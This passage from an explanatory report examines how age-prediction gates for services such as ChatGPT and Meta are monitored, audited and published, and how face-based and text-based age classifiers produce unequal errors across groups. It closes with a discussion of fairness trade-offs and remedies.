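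For audio, most of the improvement came from the numerical estimate, which was more accurate than the yes-or-no answer in every case. Requiring both answers to agree can only reduce the number of people accepted as older, so the rule will restrict at least as many adults as using either question alone would, though the study can't show how many more.

The study's main limitation is that it included no adults, so a model that answered "no" to every question would have had a perfect score. Nobody in the study was close to 13 either, so all the errors were on cases that should have been easy. Stewart and colleagues tested prompted language models on single clips, with no account history, identity check or purpose-built speech classifier, so their percentages aren't the error rates of any complete product. Newer models may also do better. The encoding fault and the replaced model are relevant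 beyond this study, because either problem could disable an accurate classifier.

### A monitoring routine

An operator can catch faults like these by running a fixed set of test cases through the whole live system every day and comparing both the scores and the resulting modes with earlier runs. The set should include cases from minors and adults of known age. Even 20 cases would have exposed the library fault. The operator needs permission to store such material and should check where it goes. Stewart and colleagues had their recordings of children deleted from one platform after discovering that it had kept them by default.

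Fixed test cases don't reflect changes in the users, so the operator also needs an alarm on the share of accounts the classifier flags as minors. With a million accounts, random variation moves this share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but school holidays can move it by far more, so the alarm should compare the share with its usual range for that time of year. The operator should also track the share separately for each country and app version. If a faulty update caused the classifier to treat every user of one version as an adult, and 5% of accounts used that version, the overall share would fall only from 22.7% to 21.6%, while the share within that version would fall to zero.

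The share of accounts flagged can stay steady even when the gate has a serious problem. If the gate began to miss 18,000 more minors and flag 18,000 more adults, the total number flagged would stay the same while the miss rate rose from 15.9% to 33.9%. The operator could detect this only by verifying ages. If it verified 100 random unflagged accounts a week and everyone cooperated, it would find about 107 missed minors in a year. Together with a good sample of flagged accounts, these checks would narrow its estimate of sensitivity to between about 82% and 87%.

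Every change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software requires a new test before launch, preferably with the old and new versions scoring the same people. Stewart and colleagues recommend stating which version a safety claim covers and when it was tested. They also recommend repeating tests on a schedule, because a supplier can replace a model without telling the companies that use it.

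The operator should also check the probabilities on a schedule, perhaps every three months. Suppose the operator verifies 1,000 random users whose reported probability is about 10% and finds that 140 are minors. If all of the classifier's odds are too low by the same factor, a true probability of 10% corresponds to a reported probability of about 7%. The operator should correct the probabilities or lower the cutoff from 10% to about 7%, then measure the error rates on different people. Testing on the people used for the correction would make the new settings look better than they are.

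### What operators publish

Neither OpenAI nor Meta included both error rates when it announced its age-prediction system. In its January 2026 post, OpenAI promised to track the rollout and improve accuracy but gave no figures, and its current help page has none either. A newspaper reported the 12% miss rate.

In August, OpenAI promised to "measure and publish what we are learning" about teenagers' use of ChatGPT. It has added under-18 evaluations to its system cards, the documents that describe its models' capabilities and risks. These evaluations test how the models answer sensitive questions from teenagers, so they help assess restricted mode but don't measure how often users are correctly placed in it.

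Meta announced its new visual age checks in May 2026 without accuracy figures, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026). Meta's settlement with the attorneys general may produce better evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that the settlement requires regular outside audits, and EFF reads it as requiring a formal accuracy assessment before Meta can rely on its own methods. But the settlement's limits cover only missed minors.

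Companies and news reports sometimes give counts instead of error rates. TechRepublic reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts belonging to under-16s in Australia, but that count doesn't show how many under-16s Meta missed or how many older users it blocked by mistake. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) describes "countless" adults' accounts caught by YouTube's age prediction, which can't be used to calculate a rate either.

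Tech Justice Law, an organization that represents families suing AI companies, wants OpenAI to commit to independent testing. Its director, Meetali Jain, argued that the public can't hold companies to their word while the companies police themselves (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). An outside tester can create false accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did, but only the operator can draw a random sample of real ones. The results would be most convincing if an independent auditor chose the sample and published the results, while the operator supplied the scores.

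A useful publication would give both error rates for each year of age near 18, the number of people tested and how the auditor found them. It would also specify whether the rates include minors who had already stated their age. These figures would help minors get around the gate much less than OpenAI's own list of the signals its classifier uses, because a 17-year-old who knows that a gate misses 30% of 17-year-olds still doesn't know what to type to get past it.

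## Unequal errors between groups of users

Error rates for each year of age can still hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 5% of the accounts in the running example, 45,000 adults and 5,000 minors, belong to people who write in a second language. The minors in this group score the same as other minors, but the adults average 1 instead of 0 because they use simpler sentences. At a cutoff of 1.0, the gate restricts half of these adults, compared with 15.9% of other adults. The overall false-alarm rate rises only from 15.9% to 17.6%, so the operator could easily overlook the problem.

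Raising this group's cutoff to 2.0 would lower its false-alarm rate to 15.9%, but the gate would then miss half of the group's minors, because the classifier is worse at separating minors from adults in this group. If the group's minors also scored a point higher than other minors, the same change would give the group the same error rates as everyone else. Tests of face age estimation include examples close to both cases.

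### Face age estimates by sex and region of birth

Hanaoka and colleagues broke down their August 2025 results by sex and by six regions of birth. The table gives the share of 17-year-olds who passed at a challenge age of 25, for a leading algorithm from Regula and an early, weaker one from Neurotechnology.

| Region of birth | Regula, girls | Regula, boys | Neurotechnology, girls | Neurotechnology, boys |
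|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 9% | 3% | 64% | 84% |
| East Africa | 7% | 0.3% | 39% | 76% |
| South Asia | 3% | 0.7% | 13% | 20% |
| South East Asia | 2% | 1.1% | 21% | 28% |
| East Asia | 1.3% | 0.2% | 24% | 36% |
| East Europe | 2% | 0.0% | 12% | 6% |

Regula's algorithm does worst on West African girls, but its miss rate for them is still lower than Neurotechnology's for almost any group. The smallest group, West African boys, had only 316 photographs, so small differences between regions may be due to chance.

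NIST found that error rates were almost always higher for female faces, but Neurotechnology's algorithm misses more boys than girls in every region except East Europe. An operator therefore can't assume that different products have the highest error rates for the same group.

NIST's (2026) report cards on individual algorithms summarize regional differences with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A low value means that the groups have similar error rates, but those rates may all be high. Across the 12 groups of 17-year-olds, Regula's coefficient is 0.59. An algorithm from the developer AIlu has a coefficient of only 0.13, but it lets through between 34% and 68% of each group.

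NIST doesn't report results by skin type. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that the usual scale, Fitzpatrick skin type, measures pigmentation poorly, that lighting and camera settings make skin tone hard to recover from a photograph, and that algorithms respond to many other facial features. They use region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity and leave out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Their regional results therefore include no figure for Black American or Black British teenagers.

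Adults face unequal treatment too. The next table compares two groups under algorithms from ROC and Youverse, again with a challenge age of 25.

| Algorithm | Group | 17-year-olds who pass | 25-year-olds sent for a further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | West African, female | 18% | 15% |
| ROC | East European, male | 0.3% | 39% |
| Youverse | West African, female | 24% | 41% |
| Youverse | East European, male | 3% | 30% |

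ROC's algorithm tends to give higher age estimates for West African women than for East European men of the same age, so a single challenge age is lax for the women and strict for the men. Youverse's algorithm performs worse on West African women at both ages, and changing the challenge age would not fix that. Youverse's algorithm would also send 48% of 30-year-old East Asian women for a further check, compared with 6% of East European men of that age.

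### Progress in 2026 and the gaps that remain

The newest age-estimation algorithms have smaller errors for some of the groups that earlier ones served badly. In April 2025, *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) listed mean errors from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women. In February 2026, a new algorithm from the company ROC had mean errors of 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 for West African men, the lowest of any submission to the NIST benchmark (Biometric Update, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). In May, Innovatrics reduced its mean error to below 3.5 years for East Africans of both sexes, and Cognitec reduced its error for East African women (Biometric Update).

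A smaller mean absolute error doesn't guarantee fewer missed minors. An algorithm that estimates ages two years too low for half of a group and two years too high for the other half has the same mean absolute error as one that always estimates two years too high, but the second lets more 17-year-olds through.

The mean error for one group is also a poor guide to the error for others. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* quotes Yoti's mean error of 1.71 years, which is for white men aged 18 to 30. An earlier Yoti algorithm in the August 2025 results let through 0.6% of 17-year-old East European boys and 14% of West African girls.

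Large gaps between groups remained in July 2026. Cognitec's algorithms judged most 16-year-olds from West Africa to be adults on all four of NIST's sets of photographs, according to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*. The British Home Office had chosen Cognitec in May to estimate ages for the immigration system, although the Home Office's own figures showed a mean error of 4.6 years for girls from Sub-Saharan Africa. Cognitec replied that every algorithm in NIST's evaluation shows such differences, that image quality often contributes, and that its own bias is low for its level of accuracy.

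A high challenge age greatly reduces this problem. At a challenge age of 25, Cognitec's 2025 algorithm let through only 6% of 16-year-old West African girls and 1% of boys. Software that is tolerable with this seven-year margin can therefore be very unfair without it.

### Who might resemble a minor in a chat

Much less is known about classifiers that infer age from behavior. Without error rates from OpenAI, outsiders can't compare ChatGPT's mistakes across groups. Stewart and colleagues tested only transcripts from children.

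The nearest measurement comes from a different task, detecting AI-written text. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61% of the essays as machine-written. The detectors treated a limited vocabulary as a sign of AI. An age classifier could similarly treat it as a sign of youth, but this study doesn't measure the size of that effect.

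Other groups are at risk of misclassification for equally plausible but unmeasured reasons. Adult students and teachers discuss homework and follow the school day, so a classifier could mistake them for children. It could also misclassify people with intellectual disabilities, some of whom write simply or enjoy children's television, and being wrongly treated as children may be especially insulting to them. Conversely, a 16-year-old who looks after a sick parent may ask about bills and prescriptions, be mistaken for an adult, and lose protections that they need more than most teenagers do.

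An operator could test these guesses with few volunteers if the difference between groups is large. If the gate restricts 50% of second-language writers and 16% of other adults, testing about 30 adults from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it restricts only 20% of second-language writers, the test would need about 1,400 adults from each group. Volunteers can state their own native language or disability, so the operator doesn't have to infer either.

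### Unequal access to the second check

Some adults can correct a mistake more easily than others. An 18-year-old with no passport or driver's license has no document to send, and someone who uses a library computer may have no camera. In the running example, 60% of flagged adults take the second check and 95% of those pass, so 43% stay restricted. If only 30% of the flagged second-language writers took it, about 72% of them would stay restricted.

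The two disadvantages multiply. After appeals, the gate would still restrict 36% of all the second-language adults and 6.8% of the others. The first group's rate would then be more than five times the second's, up from about three times before appeals. An operator that compares groups only at the first classification will miss this increase.

Poor cameras also affect groups unequally. With Youverse's algorithm and a challenge age of 25, the share of 17-year-old East African boys who passed rose from 12% on office portraits to 83% on webcam images. For East European boys, it rose from 3% to 25%.

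Checks that compare a selfie with an identity document can also make unequal errors. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the rate at which face recognition software mistakes one person for another differs by age, sex and race, even with excellent photographs. Minors in some groups may therefore find it easier to pass with somebody else's document. Software can also fail to match two photographs of the same person, and Hanaoka and colleagues note that skin tone is related to this error because of difficulties in photography. Some adults with darker skin could therefore fail the check with their own document.

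### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Even a classifier that works equally well for every group can seem unfair if the groups have different base rates. Suppose 10% of a service's users are minors in one country and 2% in another, and the running example's classifier has the same score curves in both. At a cutoff of 1.0, it catches 84.1% of minors and restricts 15.9% of adults in each country. But 37% of flagged users are minors in the first country, compared with 9.8% in the second.

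This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

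Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why with a formula that links the error rates to the positive predictive value (PPV). For an age gate, it is

false-alarm rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

where π is again the base rate. If two groups have different values of π but the same PPV and sensitivity, their false-alarm rates have to differ. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a gate that never restricts an adult.

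Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the probabilities themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: the probabilities are calibrated within each group, the average probability for minors is the same in both groups, and the average probability for adults is the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the classifier predicts perfectly.

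An operator must therefore choose which quantity to equalize. The table shows three choices for the second country, with the first country's cutoff kept at 1.0.

| What matches the first country | Score cutoff | Minors caught | Adults restricted | Flagged users who are minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 1.00 | 84% | 15.9% | 9.8% |
| Probability cutoff of 10% | 1.85 | 56% | 3.2% | 26% |
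| Positive predictive value | 2.17 | 43% | 1.5% | 37% |

"One cutoff for everyone" can therefore mean one cutoff on the classifier's score, which gives the two countries equal error rates, or one cutoff on calibrated probabilities, which minimizes total harm at a cost ratio of 9. But the probability cutoff leaves a 15-year-old in the second country much less protected, only because a smaller share of that country's users are minors.

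Equal error rates seem a better standard of fairness for an age gate than equal predictive value, since they measure the risk that a particular adult or minor faces. A flag's predictive value matters more when the flag is final, as a refusal of bail may be, than when an adult can quickly overturn it. If many adults can't quickly overturn a flag, a gate that is wrong about nine in ten of the people it flags is hard to defend, even if its error rates are equal across groups.

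### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies to the 45,000 adults and 5,000 minors who write in a second language. Total harm is calculated with a cost ratio of 9. The last row adds the easier and more accurate second check described earlier, and includes the burden of taking it. 90% of flagged adults take this check, and 98% of those who take it pass.

| Remedy | Adults restricted | Missed minors | Total harm |
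|---|---|---|---|
| None: cutoff of 1.0 for everyone | 22,500 | 800 | 29,600 |
| Group cutoff of 1.5 | 13,900 | 1,500 | 27,800 |
| Group cutoff of 2.0 | 7,100 | 2,500 | 29,600 |
| Better data, so that the group's adults average 0 | 7,100 | 800 | 14,300 |
| Cutoff of 1.0 and an easier second check | 2,700 | 900 | 11,400 |

A separate cutoff for this group does little here because the classifier tells the group's minors and adults apart poorly. The best cutoff, 1.5, reduces the harm by only 6%. If the group's minors also scored a point higher, as in the second case at the start of this section, a cutoff of 2.0 would reduce the harm by 39%.

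Better data can help both the minors and the adults in a group, but the gains may be uneven. Neurotechnology's first algorithm let through 84% of 17-year-old West African boys, and its second let through 10%. For East Asian boys, the share stayed about the same, at 37%. NIST doesn't report what the company changed. Cognitec says it is trying to reduce bias by diversifying its training and test data and changing how it trains its networks.

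The easier check gives the best result in the table, but only if enough of the group uses it. If 30% of the flagged adults used it instead of 90%, about 15,900 would stay restricted. The operator should offer several kinds of proof, including at least one that doesn't require a camera or a passport, such as a lookup through a mobile carrier.

Another option is to make the gate stricter for everyone. With Regula's algorithm, raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 lowers the share of girls aged 14 to 17 who pass from 1.2% to 0.3%, and the share of boys the same age from 0.3% to 0.1%. The gap shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2 percentage points, but the share of adults who need a further check rises from 12.6% to 19.0%.

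#### The objection to group cutoffs

To apply a different cutoff to each group, the operator has to know each user's group. For ethnicity or disability, the operator usually has to ask for or infer information more sensitive than age. European data protection law restricts processing data that reveals ethnic origin or health, and in the United States a cutoff based on race could violate civil rights law. Inference will also put some users in the wrong group, so they will get a cutoff meant for another group.

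Minors could also exploit a lenient cutoff for second-language writers. If that cutoff were 2.0, a typical 15-year-old could raise their chance of getting full mode from 16% to 50% by convincing the system that English was their second language.

Supporters of group cutoffs can reply that a single cutoff also affects who is harmed. An operator that keeps its cutoff knowing that the gate restricts half of all second-language adults has chosen who bears the errors, as much as one that sets two cutoffs. Not recording users' groups makes the harm harder to find without making the outcome neutral.

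This reply is a strong argument for measuring the differences, but a weaker one for inferring every user's ethnicity or disability. An operator can learn the error rates from volunteers, use the results to improve the classifier, and make the second check easier for the people it fails most often. Separate cutoffs are easier to justify for less sensitive attributes that the operator already knows, such as the country where the account is registered. Even then, the operator should check that the new cutoff reduces the total harm to that country's minors and adults.
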